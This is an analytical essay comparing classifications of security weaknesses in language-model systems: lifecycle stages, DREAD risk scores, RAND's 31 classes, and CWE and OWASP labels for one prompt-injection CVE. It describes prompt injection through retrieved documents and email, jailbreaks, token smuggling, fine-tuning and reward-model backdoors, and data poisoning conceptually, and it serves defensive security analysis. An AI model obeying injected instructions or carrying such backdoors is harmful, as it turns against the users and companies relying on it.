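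The rule selected hallucination, one of the two most studied of the eight. Researchers have written a great deal about false output, but many do not consider it a security problem, and security surveys often omit it. The rule is therefore a fair test of what four surveys covered, but it does not reliably identify what researchers have neglected.

In a well-known experiment, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by checking 1,800 candidate passages from its outputs. De Maio and colleagues cite the experiment under training, as memorization, and under inference, as model inversion (recovering training data by querying a model). Both placements are reasonable because the weakness arises in training and the attack comes later.

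Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal divide attacks into only two classes, those during training and those on trained models. They don't describe a literature search. They call the first class "causative" because the attacker can influence the training data. But the class includes gradient leakage, in which an attacker reconstructs private text from the updates that computers exchange while training a model together. The attacker can do this just by reading the updates, without influencing the training data.

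The two-class scheme's training class also includes backdoors triggered by demonstrations, the worked examples that a user or developer puts in a prompt. In the attack as described, the attacker changes only those examples, which normally happens after training. The scheme also excludes model stealing, yet its entry on data extraction begins by explaining how an attacker can copy a model's behaviour through queries. These cases are as hard to place in two classes as in eight.

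### Sorting attacks by target

*A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by their target and by the three traditional security objectives (confidentiality, integrity and availability), rather than by lifecycle stage. It covers attacks on the prompts and responses that pass between a user and a model, by someone with little or no knowledge of the model's internals. It excludes training backdoors, direct changes to a model and ordinary attacks on the computers that run it.

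| Target | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Eavesdropping | Altering a prompt or response on its way | Blocking messages or burying the answer in clutter |
| Model | Copying the model; finding out whether a text was in its training data | Prompt injection | Prompts that take excessive computation |

Derner and colleagues also classify data poisoning as an attack on the model, but they use the term narrowly to mean holding many misleading conversations, or giving false feedback, in the hope that the company will train on them.

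The third target is somebody outside the conversation, such as a person who receives a phishing email that the model wrote. These attacks can threaten any of the three objectives. De Maio and colleagues list the same activity as a vulnerability, which they call "model misuse", although they say its aim is not to compromise the model. Writing a phishing email is a harmful use of a model, and any vulnerability lies in whatever allowed the request through. A category for third parties lets researchers record who is harmed without deciding whether the model had a vulnerability.

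Derner and colleagues took the opposite approach to Natanzi and Tang and wanted their categories to be mutually exclusive. One of their own tests shows how difficult this is. They put an instruction to answer wrongly before a harmless question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o named Lisbon as the capital of Spain. They classify this as prompt tampering, an attack on the user, but it also fits their definition of prompt injection, an attack on the model. A labeller could not choose between the two without knowing who inserted the instruction and why.

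They recognise that attackers combine methods. In their example, an attacker gets a model to reveal information about a company's staff, has it write a phishing email to one of them, and then breaks into the company. Exclusive categories work better if a labeller treats these as three separate attacks. Natanzi and Tang's sheet could record the whole sequence as one item.

### Scoring fifty attacks

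Zahid and colleagues list 39 attacks on models and 11 on the infrastructure around them, then score all 50 for schools and universities. They use DREAD, which stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 10 in steps of 2.5, and the risk is the average:

risk = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) / 5

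Misleading output scores 5 for damage, a breach of personal data scores 7.5, and a shutdown or financial loss scores 10. The score for affected users ranges from 2.5 for one person to 10 for everyone connected with the institution. An attack scores highest on the other three criteria when it is simple and needs no inside knowledge.

| Attack | Damage | Reprod. | Exploit. | Users | Discov. | Risk |
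|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 (critical) |
| Supply chain attack | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 (high) |
| Backdoor added in fine-tuning | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 (high) |
| Token manipulation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 6.5 (medium) |
| Token-level jailbreak | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5.5 (medium) |

Four attacks were rated critical, each with a score of 9: direct injection, adversarial prompts, multi-step jailbreaks, and token smuggling, which disguises forbidden words so that a filter misses them. Another 32 were rated high, 14 medium and none low.

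Zahid and colleagues describe the five criteria as independent, but three of them largely measure how easy an attack is. Reproducibility and exploitability have identical scores for 33 of the 50 attacks. Because ease makes up about three fifths of the result, a simple attack that produces misleading answers can outrank a difficult one that shuts down a university's systems. That may suit a school worried about students trying easy attacks, but it would be a poor way for a research hospital to set priorities.

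The levels are also very sensitive to small changes. Moving one criterion by one step changes the average by 0.5, which could put 29 of the 50 attacks in a different level. Ten attacks score 8.5, one step from critical. Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective judgements by members of their team and that other experts would probably score the attacks differently. They do not say how many people scored the attacks or how closely the scorers agreed.

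Some scores conflict with other parts of the paper. One table rates the fine-tuning backdoor as highly complex, but its exploitability score is 10, which means easy. The scale gives attacks that need specialised skills a 5, which would lower the backdoor's risk from 7 to 6, or medium. Token manipulation could also be classed as a token-level jailbreak, according to the paper, but the two have different scores on the grounds that one is much easier to discover. In a worked example, raising ransomware's reproducibility from 5 to 10 increases its risk from 7 to 9.5, or critical, but the correct result is 8.

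The list is probably most useful as a worksheet that a university can rescore for its own systems. The published scores are based on generally accepted uses of language models in education, so direct injection gets a 9 whether the target is a tutoring chatbot or an assistant that can change grades.

Natanzi and Tang try to account for that difference. They make risk depend on exposure, the feasibility of the attack, its impact, the maturity of the defences, and observability, meaning how well the organisation could reconstruct what happened. But they give no formula for combining these factors, so two organisations could weigh them differently. They also rate five of their seven example deployments as high priority, so the ratings don't help much in deciding what to fix first.

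### What a count of papers measures

De Maio and colleagues count 18 papers on training, 39 on inference and 10 on deployment. These add up to 67 rather than 66 because they count the GPT-2 experiment in two phases. They conclude that deployment may be under-researched, but the counts are weak evidence for this because the selection rule largely determined how many papers each topic received.

In the review by De Maio and colleagues, the inference topics chosen for detailed treatment have 39 papers, of which 18 are on misuse and 10 on hallucination. Prompt injection has one and jailbreaks have two, because the reviewers considered these topics well covered elsewhere and cited only a few key works. The review also excludes technical reports, where companies often describe problems in deployed systems. By contrast, half of the reported flaws that Wang and colleagues classified were in applications.

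The number of papers per year is also a poor measure of danger. De Maio and colleagues found two papers from 2021 and 31 from 2024, but the whole field grew quickly in that period. Deployment papers are probably scarce in part because few researchers can experiment on a company's live assistant with access to real email, whereas they can attack a model with public weights on their own computers as often as they like.

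The individual experiments are better evidence than the counts, and they provide measurements that no register of software flaws contains. In one that De Maio and colleagues cite, 0.85 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) that GPT-3.5 Turbo generated under attack came from memorized training text. In another, automatically generated jailbreaks got Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to produce up to 88 per cent of a set of harmful strings.

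These success rates come from a test on models that are now several generations old. To estimate how often attackers succeed against current products, researchers would need data from the companies that run them, such as a random sample of conversations in which people tried to get past the safety policy, including attempts that the company's filters missed.

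## Classifications built from system architecture

In architectural risk analysis, an analyst diagrams the parts of a system and the data that flows between them, then asks what input each part accepts, who can influence that input, and what would happen if it were wrong or malicious. Bug reports, votes and published papers, by contrast, all depend on somebody having noticed a problem.

For SQLBot, the diagram would have a chat box, the code that builds the prompt, the model, the code that runs the SQL, and the database. An analyst would see that the code that runs the SQL takes commands from a model whose input a stranger can write, and would ask what checks those commands. The analyst could also use the diagram to look for risks outside the CVE record. If the tool gives the model the resulting rows to summarise, an instruction hidden in a customer's stored address would end up in the prompt.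 But the diagram can't show whether the programmers included the check, or how often other programmers forget it.

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning applied this method to machine learning in general in 2020 and listed 78 risks. Its 2024 analysis of language models lists 81 and marks ten as the most important. Another group of 23 risks covers what happens inside the "black box" that the model's developer controls, such as the choice and cleaning of training data. Gary McGraw, who runs the institute, wants governments to regulate that part and described the 23 risks in a talk as "screaming out for regulation".

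The first of the ten risks is recurrent pollution, in which models produce false text, people put it on the web, and developers collect it to train the next models. It involves no attack and no bug in a software package, so it would never get a CVE number.

In an interview with Farrow for the computing association USENIX, McGraw said that "you cannot pen test your way to security". A penetration test is an attack commissioned by the system's owner. McGraw is right that a system can withstand every known attack and fail against the next one, but testing is still the better way to find out which of the 81 risks a particular product has. Architectural analysis also depends on an up-to-date account of the system. In the same interview, McGraw described conversations with ChatGPT as intentionally short, and a diagram based on that would leave out an agent that works for hours and keeps a memory.

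Analysts can also divide the same system in different ways. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) uses five layers: user interface, application, model, infrastructure and data sources. It puts direct prompt injection under user interface and indirect injection through plugins under application. It also splits poisoning, putting tampering with training data under infrastructure and contamination of public text collections under data sources. This helps a company decide which team should act, but someone counting poisoning cases would have to check both layers.

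*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) bases its classification on both agent architecture and a literature review. Its four layers come from the architecture, and its 13 types of vulnerability come from coding 85 papers by their main attack mechanism. The layers make it easier to see where an attack starts, although many attacks spread to other layers. But a part of an agent with no published attacks won't have a vulnerability type, and finding such parts is one of the main reasons to start from the architecture.

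### RAND's 31 classes

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines the components of generative AI in more detail, from the training data and tokenization (splitting text into small units) through the transformer layers that do the model's calculations to the interfaces people use. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws. These tend to come from the make-up of the data, how a model learns, or trade-offs in what developers train it to do.

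Classifications built from system architecture cover weaknesses rather than attack techniques. A jailbreak, for instance, is an attack. The weakness behind it may be that the model learned to refuse from a limited set of examples and doesn't recognise a forbidden request in unfamiliar wording. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably involves a trade-off, because it can also make the model more likely to follow instructions in a hostile document.

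Alhajjar and colleagues consider training data the component with the greatest overall risk. Poisoned or unverified data can introduce a weakness during development that persists and spreads to every deployment. Because thousands of applications may use one model, such a weakness can affect them all, whereas a malicious document in a retrieval store affects only the applications that read that store.

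This ranking doesn't mean that attackers poison training data more often than they inject prompts. It also doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that only about 7 per cent of flaws were in their data layer, because they counted defects in the software that stores and indexes data. That software can work correctly while holding poisoned text.

The ranking is also less useful to a company that rents a model, because it usually can't inspect the training data. Such a company has more control over the context window (all the text a model can take into account at once) and the retrieval system, both of which Alhajjar and colleagues also include among the highest-threat areas. They also describe prompt boundaries, which are supposed to separate the developer's instructions from other text, as a major point of exposure.

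### Why many flaws are only partly patchable

A developer can fix a SQL injection flaw by changing some code and releasing a new version, which removes the flaw from every copy that users update. Changing code in this way does not remove a weakness that a model has learned. Further training may make an attack work less often without stopping it, and the weakness may return in the next model if the developer uses the same data. Alhajjar and colleagues therefore recommend treating some classes of vulnerability as structural risks. Owners would accept that some of the weakness will remain, and would restrict what the system can do, check where its data came from and monitor its behaviour.

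They compare these classes to architectural weaknesses in older kinds of computing, and the comparison is fair. Spectre, a family of processor design flaws disclosed in 2018, also lasted through several generations of chips, and software updates reduced the danger without removing the cause.

Whether a flaw is "partly patchable" depends on what someone is patching. Removing an assistant's permission to send email completely closes one route to harm, but the model remains as easy to deceive as before. A classification of models would still list the weakness, while a classification of whole systems could reasonably list that flaw as fixed.

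NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof that it says supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorems set limits on what formal systems can prove. The conclusion is close to RAND's advice, but the owner of a particular product can't learn from a general proof how much the next update will help.

Learned weaknesses are also harder to test for, because the same attack may fail on one attempt and succeed on another. Alhajjar and colleagues call for tests that allow for this. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working on each independent attempt, a single failure is almost no evidence that the system is safe. A tester who tries the attack 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once, and needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance.

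They also want clear criteria for adding AI weaknesses to existing registers. Adding them would take more than new category names, because an advisory's fields for affected and fixed versions don't suit a weakness that may persist in a milder form through several versions of a model.

### Thirty-two stages and the rule for dividing them

RAND's analysis concentrates on the parts of a generative system. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) begin with the work people do on the system, from finding data to retiring the model. They argue that existing lifecycles follow the engineers' workflow and therefore group activities that attackers reach in different ways.

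They start a new stage when at least one of three things changes enough to alter the security concerns:

- the threat actors, meaning the people who could attack at that point
- the exposed artifacts, such as training examples, model files or settings
- the access model, meaning how someone reaches those artifacts and with what privileges

The classification has 32 stages in four layers. Batzolis and colleagues say that 19 of them refine categories from earlier work and that the other 13 had not been treated as separate stages before.

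| Layer | Stages refined from earlier work | Stages added |
|---|---|---|
| Data (6) | Sourcing, preprocessing, versioning | Annotation, synthetic data, provenance and integrity |
| Model (9) | Acquisition, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, evaluation, packaging | Alignment, optimization, signing, red teaming |
| Distribution (5) | Registry, distribution, dependencies | Updates, AI bill of materials |
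| Application (12) | Serving, inference, orchestration, vector store, retrieval, monitoring, output filtering, feedback collection | Interaction between models, input validation, agency and permission control, decommissioning |

Signing a model file attaches a cryptographic mark that lets a recipient check that nobody has changed it. Red teaming means attacking a model to test it. An AI bill of materials lists the data, models and software that went into a system. Optimization, which includes compressing a model, is a separate stage partly because a model can seem harmless at full precision but behave differently once compressed.

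The updates stage is one of the better arguments for the rule. A company may examine a model carefully before installing it and then accept every later update automatically, so someone who controls the update channel could deliver a harmful file that the company would have caught in the first examination. A scheme with a single "distribution" stage would not separate the initial installation from these later updates.

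Batzolis and colleagues distinguish four kinds of threat actor. External adversaries have no legitimate access, insiders work on the data or model, and supply chain intermediaries run model hubs or maintain software libraries. End users are a separate group because they are already logged in, so controls at the edge of the network do little against them. Output filters and limits on permissions can help.

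The classification adds 12 divisions for LLMOps, the day-to-day running of models, which it treats as supporting all four layers. An attacker who controlled the automated release process could install a poisoned model, alter the records so that it appeared to have passed its tests, and turn off the alerts. Nine governance categories, which match laws and standards to the layers, bring the total to 53.

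### Separating fine-tuning from alignment

Batzolis and colleagues illustrate the rule with two activities that many schemes combine. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on instructions paired with good answers. In alignment, as the paper defines it, people compare answers and say which they prefer. Developers often use these preferences to train a reward model, a second model that scores the main model's answers during further training.

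| | Supervised fine-tuning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who could tamper | Data curators | Preference evaluators, reward model trainers |
| What they could change | Pairs of instructions and answers | Preference rankings, reward models |
| Form of poisoning | Planted instructions | False rankings, a backdoor in the reward model |

The two therefore need separate checks, one for planted examples among the fine-tuning answers and one for alignment rankings that put the worse answer first. Alignment usually follows fine-tuning, so a developer who has to redo the fine-tuning will normally have to redo the alignment too, while bad rankings may require repeating only the alignment.

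The example supports the separation, but less fully than Batzolis and colleagues suggest. They say that all three dimensions differ, but they don't explain how the access model differs. The threat actors differ mostly in job title, since their definition of insiders includes both annotators and preference evaluators. In a small company, the same contractors might write the answers and rank them. The artifacts clearly differ, however, and under the rule one difference is enough to justify the separation.

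The rule would probably produce more than 32 stages if it were applied consistently. Many developers also train models on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. The people who write the tasks and graders could tamper with them, and these artifacts are neither example answers nor preference rankings. This training should have its own stage for the same reason that alignment is separate from fine-tuning, but it doesn't.

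### How far the evidence goes

Batzolis and colleagues derived their stages by analysing earlier frameworks and research, and say they have not validated the stages with data. They call the boundary rule a heuristic rather than a formal procedure. They don't report having several people apply it independently, so another team might end up with 25 or 40 stages.

Batzolis and colleagues map three kinds of attack to the stages, but only as illustrations. They map one of these, the use of Hugging Face model files that could run code when loaded, to stages 2.7 to 3.2, and say that a two-phase scheme would obscure where the trust boundary failed. But that range contains five stages, from packaging to distribution, so their own scheme only narrows down where the failure occurred. The other two examples fit better. Poisoned reward models belong under alignment, and the manipulation of agents through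 their tools belongs under agency and permission control.

The scheme also depends on published research more than its method might suggest. Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept some activities together because too little research exists to justify separating them. They plan a follow-up study that maps known threats, attacks and controls to the stages. The mapping would show which stages are empty or overcrowded, but testing whether people can tell neighbouring stages apart would require independent labelling.

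### Three meanings of "lifecycle"

Batzolis and colleagues count two phases, training and deployment, in NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and 32 stages in their own. Some of the schemes with numbers of divisions between these divide different things, so the number of divisions alone is a poor guide to how detailed a scheme is.

The most familiar meaning of "lifecycle" is a series of periods in time. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, uses the word in this sense. Its five phases are secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*.

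Other researchers use "stage" for the components of a software stack. The 13 "stages" in the study of 529 flaws include vector databases, gateways and front ends, all of which may run at the same time. The researchers have since retitled the study *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), and its main table now labels the same kind of list "components". The abstract still refers to 12 lifecycle stages, while the passage on project selection gives 13. The earlier version's "data indexing" stage, with 21 flaws, seems to have become "RAG frameworks" (retrieval-augmented generation, or answering with the help of retrieval), also with 21. The new name is better because it describes a kind of software rather than a period of time.

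Half of the flaws in the study were in the application layer, but they didn't necessarily all arise after the model was finished. Programmers can introduce a flaw in a chat interface while another team is still training the model that the interface will use.

The third meaning is a set of trust boundaries, or places where data or control passes between people or programs that shouldn't fully trust each other. Batzolis and colleagues try to base all their divisions on these boundaries. Natanzi and Tang say their eight stages are "not merely chronological" but also security boundaries. At their retrieval stage, for example, text that somebody else can change enters the system.

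An attacker might add a hostile document to a company's retrieval store six months after launch. A classification by time puts this attack under operation or maintenance. A classification by component puts it under retrieval, even though the retrieval software may have no defect. A classification by trust boundary puts it at the point where the document's text enters the prompt and the model may treat it as an instruction. Two charts of "flaws by lifecycle stage" could therefore place the attack differently without either labeller making a mistake.

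*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) avoids some of this confusion by giving each vulnerability separate labels for the phase in which it first appears, the software layer it affects, and the system or network surface that an attacker finally compromises. The first two labels match the time and component meanings. The third records where the damage ends up, which may be well past the boundary that failed.

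Separate labels still need careful definitions. This framework assigns the reconstruction of GPT-J's training data to pretraining and lists a store of saved model copies as the affected software. Memorization begins in pretraining, but the framework's stated rule is to choose the earliest phase in which someone can trigger the flaw. That could be a later phase if nobody outside the company can reach the model until its release. The framework also takes its four phases from NIST, but Batzolis and colleagues count only two in NIST's taxonomy.

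| Scheme | Divisions | Mainly divides by | Separate place for retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | 2: training, deployment | Time | No |
| De Maio and colleagues | 3: training, inference, deployment | Time | No |
| *Multi-Agent Framework* | 4: pretraining, fine-tuning, learning from human feedback, deployment | Time, with separate labels for software and surface | No |
| ETSI | 5: design, development, deployment, maintenance, end of life | Time | Yes |
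| *STRIDE-AI* | 5: user interface, application, model, infrastructure, data sources | Component | No |
| Natanzi and Tang | 8: data collection to deployment and maintenance | Time and trust boundary | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 13, later 12, in 3 layers | Component | No |
| Batzolis and colleagues | 32 in 4 layers | Trust boundary, with some time and component | Yes |

The last row is a mixture because some of the 32 stages are hard to see as boundaries. A vector store is a component, decommissioning is a period, and input validation and output filtering are defences. A flaw in an input filter belongs under input validation, but if a system has no input filter, a labeller could choose either input validation or inference, where the attack succeeds.

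### What finer division gains and costs

Researchers have good reason to collect more detail than their first analysis needs, because they can always merge detailed labels later. If they record only "training", they would have to reread every report to separate fine-tuning from alignment.

Dividing the distribution layer into packaging, signing and registry stages is useful only if reports identify the stage, and short advisories rarely do. An "unknown" option at each level would let labellers record "distribution layer, stage unknown" instead of guessing.

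Finer categories also give labellers more ways to disagree. Two labellers who choose the same fine category must agree on the broader one that contains it, so merging categories can raise their raw agreement but never lower it. Kappa can still fall, because merging changes the agreement expected by chance. A study with 32 stages should therefore report agreement for both the fine and the broad categories.

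The counts also get small. The 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled would average about three per stage across 32 stages, and many stages would probably have none because real flaws cluster.

Using the scheme as a checklist mostly requires time and attention from a company. Batzolis and colleagues concede that 53 divisions are a lot to keep in mind, and they suggest adopting the scheme in three steps. A company would start with the four layers and the points where responsibility passes from one to the next. It would then add the 13 new stages to its existing framework, and finally adopt the full set of divisions as its security work matures.

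A company that only rents a model could shorten the list further. The data and model layers hold 15 of the 32 stages, and for most of those the company can do little except ask the supplier for evidence. Batzolis and colleagues warn that organisations that skip a stage inherit the risk it was meant to address, but this applies only where the risk exists. A company whose product uses a single model loses nothing by skipping the stage on interaction between models.

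Even with 32 stages, the classification has no separate stage for at least one important path, the loop by which users' feedback becomes training data for the next model. Batzolis and colleagues split this loop across feedback collection, data sourcing and one of the LLMOps divisions. An organisation that gives each stage to a different team would need someone to follow the data through all three.

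### The missing end of the lifecycle

Batzolis and colleagues compare their framework with 12 other frameworks and studies, only two of which cover the retirement of a model: the ETSI standard and guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The comparison is a little harsh, because some of the other ten, such as MITRE ATLAS, were never meant to describe a lifecycle. It also conflicts with their statement that none of the frameworks they surveyed include any of their 13 added stages, since decommissioning is one of the 13.

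Even frameworks that include retirement cover it only briefly. The April 2025 version of ETSI's requirements had 13 principles: four on design, five on development, one on deployment, two on maintenance, and one on end of life, which called for the proper disposal of data and models.

Batzolis and colleagues point out that the weights of a retired model may still contain private data that someone could extract. Access keys may still work after everyone has forgotten them. An attacker may also be able to register a withdrawn model's name on a public hub, so that software still requesting that name receives the attacker's file.

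Catalogues based on reports are likely to miss these problems, which are rarely defects in a package. Bug hunters also have little reason to examine a product its maker has abandoned, especially if nobody will pay for the report.

Retirement also differs between systems. The owner of a hosted model can shut down the servers, but still has to deal with stored conversations, fine-tuned copies and the retrieval index, which may contain private documents. A developer that has published a model's weights can remove the official download and warn people to stop using it, but can't delete the copies they already have.

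## Where the classifications agree, disagree and leave gaps

### One flaw under five schemes

The port-lookup tool in advisory GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf is a useful test of the classifications because an attack on it passes through a prompt, a model, the tool and an operating system command. In the table below, the CWE labels come from the advisory and the OWASP labels come from Shifat and colleagues. The other three rows are inferences from how each scheme defines its divisions.

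| Scheme | Label | Facts included | Facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | Command injection (CWE-77); operating system command injection (CWE-78) | The coding mistake | The model's part in the attack |
| OWASP | Prompt injection; improper output handling; excessive agency | The route through the model to the tool | The line of code to repair |
| Natanzi and Tang's eight stages | Prompting or retrieval; tool execution | Where the attacker's text enters and where it does harm | The programmer's mistake |
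| Batzolis and colleagues' 32 stages | Agency and permission control; perhaps dependencies | Control over the tool, and its origin outside the company | The type of coding mistake |
| RAND's 31 classes | A weakness at the prompt boundary | The model's failure to separate instructions from other text | The unsafe command |

These labels don't contradict each other, but some facts are easily lost when one database draws on another. NVD's *CVE-2025-54994 Detail* covers the same flaw and lists only CWE-78. It warns about "untrusted user input" but doesn't mention language models or prompt injection, so someone searching the NVD for "prompt injection" would miss the flaw. OSV's copy of the advisory does explain how an attack passes through the model.

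Two of MITRE's classes don't fit the port tool either. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts badly, and CWE-1426 covers products that call a model and fail to check its output. The port tool only answers calls, so it does neither. Those classes might fit the assistant that makes the call, but the advisory isn't about any particular assistant.

Excessive agency is the most debatable of the three OWASP labels on this flaw, since the tool has one narrow job and can run other commands only because of the coding mistake. MITRE treats "excessive agency" as another name for CWE-250, running with unnecessary privileges, while Singh and colleagues match it to missing authorization and missing authentication. Their table matches the three labels to nine CWE classes. Only one of the nine, CWE-77, is on the advisory, and the nine don't include the more exact CWE-78. Anyone combining a dataset labelled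 by OWASP category with one labelled by CWE would have to read the advisories.

The attack may not work as described, because the code quoted in the advisory declares that the port must be a number. If the server enforces this, it would reject a port that contained a command. The CWE labels would still be reasonable, because joining outside input to a command is unsafe and the package is a starter kit that other programmers are meant to adapt. The OWASP labels depend more on whether the attack works.

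The severity score of 9.3 out of 10 assumes that someone can attack over a network without privileges or any action by a user. The server communicates with its client, normally a program on the same machine, through standard input and output. The network rating therefore makes most sense if the attacker reaches the server through the model, although none of the score's coded fields refers to a model.

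### Flaws that cross stages

The port tool's flaw crosses stages much as SQLBot's does. It began when the tool was written, an activity that has no separate stage among the 32. If a study allows several stages per flaw, the stages where many attacks end, such as tool execution, will include flaws that began elsewhere.

Recording weaknesses as a chain preserves their order. MITRE lists one flaw in which prompt injection makes a framework fetch a web address the attacker chooses, and another in which it makes an SQL-generating library run Python code. Each chain stays within one product, but the attack on the port tool runs through one supplier's assistant and another's tool, and the CVE record covers only the tool. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued at a forum in July 2026 that CVE information should better show attack paths and related vulnerabilities, according to the CVE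 Program (2026).

The split between suppliers also affects what counts as repaired. Version 0.0.13 of the port tool fixes the command, and a company that installs it can reasonably mark the flaw as closed. But the company's assistant may still obey an instruction hidden in a web page and misuse a different tool. If the company measures its progress by closed records, it will overestimate its improvement.

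### The dispute over novelty

Shifat and colleagues found no new kinds of coding defect in packages that use language models, whereas Alhajjar and colleagues say that most of RAND's 31 classes differ fundamentally from software flaws. Both can be right about the same attack, because they mostly studied different things. An advisory describes a fault in code that people install, while RAND's classes also cover what a model has learned. In the port tool, the unsafe command is a very old kind of mistake, but the model's tendency to follow a stranger's instruction is much closer to what RAND describes.

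The classifications disagree, however, about flaws where the model connects to ordinary code. MITRE notes that many prompt injection flaws look like typical injection, except that the harmful input comes from a model instead of directly from the attacker. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores an attacker's text and later puts it into a database command. MITRE also thinks that AI researchers overemphasise the distinction between control and data. It regards a weakness as a kind of insecure behaviour, which may come from code, settings or what a model learned.

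The comparison works well for the port tool, because the same repair would have worked if the harmful text had come from a stored web form. The comparison works less well for the assistant, because its developer has no equally reliable way to make the model ignore instructions in the text it reads.

MITRE's own list partly settles the dispute, because it includes weaknesses that only software with a model can have. MITRE added CWE-1426 in July 2024 and CWE-1427 that November, so both were available when the advisories in Shifat and colleagues' study were written. But MITRE classifies CWE-1427 as a type of command injection, an older category, and still discourages people from assigning CWE-1426 to real flaws.

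Few records use either class. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 for CWE-1427, the latest from August 2026, and its *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three for CWE-1426. Yet Wang and colleagues, who did their own labelling, put 28 of their 529 flaws in CWE-1426. The difference probably reflects who chose the label, and MITRE's advice against using it, more than how common the weakness is.

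A better test of novelty is whether the old remedies work. One of MITRE's two examples of CWE-1427 is a small application that asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE entries. A user can type an extra request after the entry number, and the application passes it to the model. MITRE's fix is to accept only text formatted as an entry number, which is ordinary input validation and solves the problem completely. An assistant that summarises email can't use this fix because it has to accept whatever people write.

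MITRE's other example is an agent whose instructions contain a secret token. The first fix is to tell the model never to reveal the token, which MITRE says reduces the risk considerably. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the instructions altogether. It advises developers to test again whenever they change the model, and to run the same test several times. Repeating an identical test would be pointless for most missing checks in ordinary code.

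MITRE's *CWE-1434* is closer still to RAND's account, because it is a weakness on the standard list that a developer can reduce but not remove. It covers unsafe settings for running a model, such as temperature, which controls how readily the model chooses less likely words. In MITRE's example, a coding assistant with a high temperature recommends software packages that don't exist, and an attacker who guesses one of the names can publish a harmful package under it. A lower temperature makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and MITRE says that nobody can determine the best value in advance.

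However, when MITRE added this class in September 2025, it knew of no clear example among CVE records. It suspects that reports tend to describe the damage rather than the setting that caused it. That is plausible, but the class still rests more on reasoning and outside research than on recorded flaws, as does much of the case for novelty. The advisories are good evidence that attackers reach old defects by a new route. The claim that RAND's 31 classes are fundamentally different would be stronger if each class had a documented case in which the usual software repair had failed.

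### Why so few records concern training data

Wang and colleagues' data layer, with 7 per cent of the flaws, covers software that handles data, not the data itself, so the figure doesn't conflict with RAND's ranking of training data as the greatest overall risk. Alhajjar and colleagues use "data" more broadly. The "data layers" where they recommend security controls include context windows and retrieval systems as well as training data. Wang and colleagues count nine flaws in retrieval systems, which they place in the application layer. Adding those nine and all 28 flaws involving unchecked model output would raise the data layer from 37 flaws to only 74 at most, or 14 per cent, and none of the 74 necessarily involves poisoned training data.

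The low count also reflects what people can find and report. Suppose one poisoned dataset affects a model used in 1,000 applications, and one of those applications also has a path traversal flaw. The flaw would get one CVE record, while the poisoning would get at most one, and only if somebody noticed the odd behaviour, traced it to the data and persuaded a CVE assigner that it qualified. A simple count would therefore give the poisoning no more weight than a flaw in a single application.

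Published records can't support RAND's ranking either, because they don't show how often attackers have poisoned a commercial model's training data.

### What each kind of evidence covers

The table below rates how well each kind of evidence covers six types of problem. The ratings are judgements based on how people collect the evidence. "Good" means the evidence regularly reveals such problems, "some" means it reveals them under favourable conditions, and "little" means it rarely reveals them.

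| Problem | CVE records | Advisories | Incident databases | Votes | Research reviews | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding defects in packages | Good | Good | Little | Some | Some | Some |
| Poisoned training data | Little | Little | Little | Some | Good | Good |
| Flaws in closed, hosted models | Little | Little | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Harmful output without an attacker | None | None | Good | Some | Some | Good |
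| Failures among several agents | Little | Little | Little | Some | Some | Some |
| Problems after retirement | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little | Some |

The columns reflect different kinds of evidence. A "good" for architecture means an analyst can identify where a problem could arise, even if it has never happened, while a "good" for research reviews usually means someone has produced the problem in a test. Votes can cover anything the voters have thought of, but they show only that voters are concerned about a problem, not that it has occurred.

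For closed models, how much is published about a flaw depends heavily on whether customers install the software. GCVE lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the code-management platform GitLab that could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a task or bug report). The record gives the exact ranges of affected versions, which customers who run GitLab on their own servers need in order to update. A company with a purely hosted assistant could fix the same flaw overnight and publish nothing. Researchers can test a hosted assistant from outside, but if its behaviour changes, they usually can't tell whether the company changed the weights, a filter or the hidden instructions.

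All of these methods have trouble with failures among several agents. Suppose one agent summarises a supplier's email, another approves an invoice based on the summary, and a third sends the payment. Each agent may pass its own tests, yet money is lost because the approving agent trusts the summary more than it would have trusted the original email. No package is faulty, so there is nothing to put in an advisory. An incident database might record the loss without anyone knowing how the agents had divided the work. A diagram would show the path from email to payment, unless the agents choose which other agents to work with at run time.

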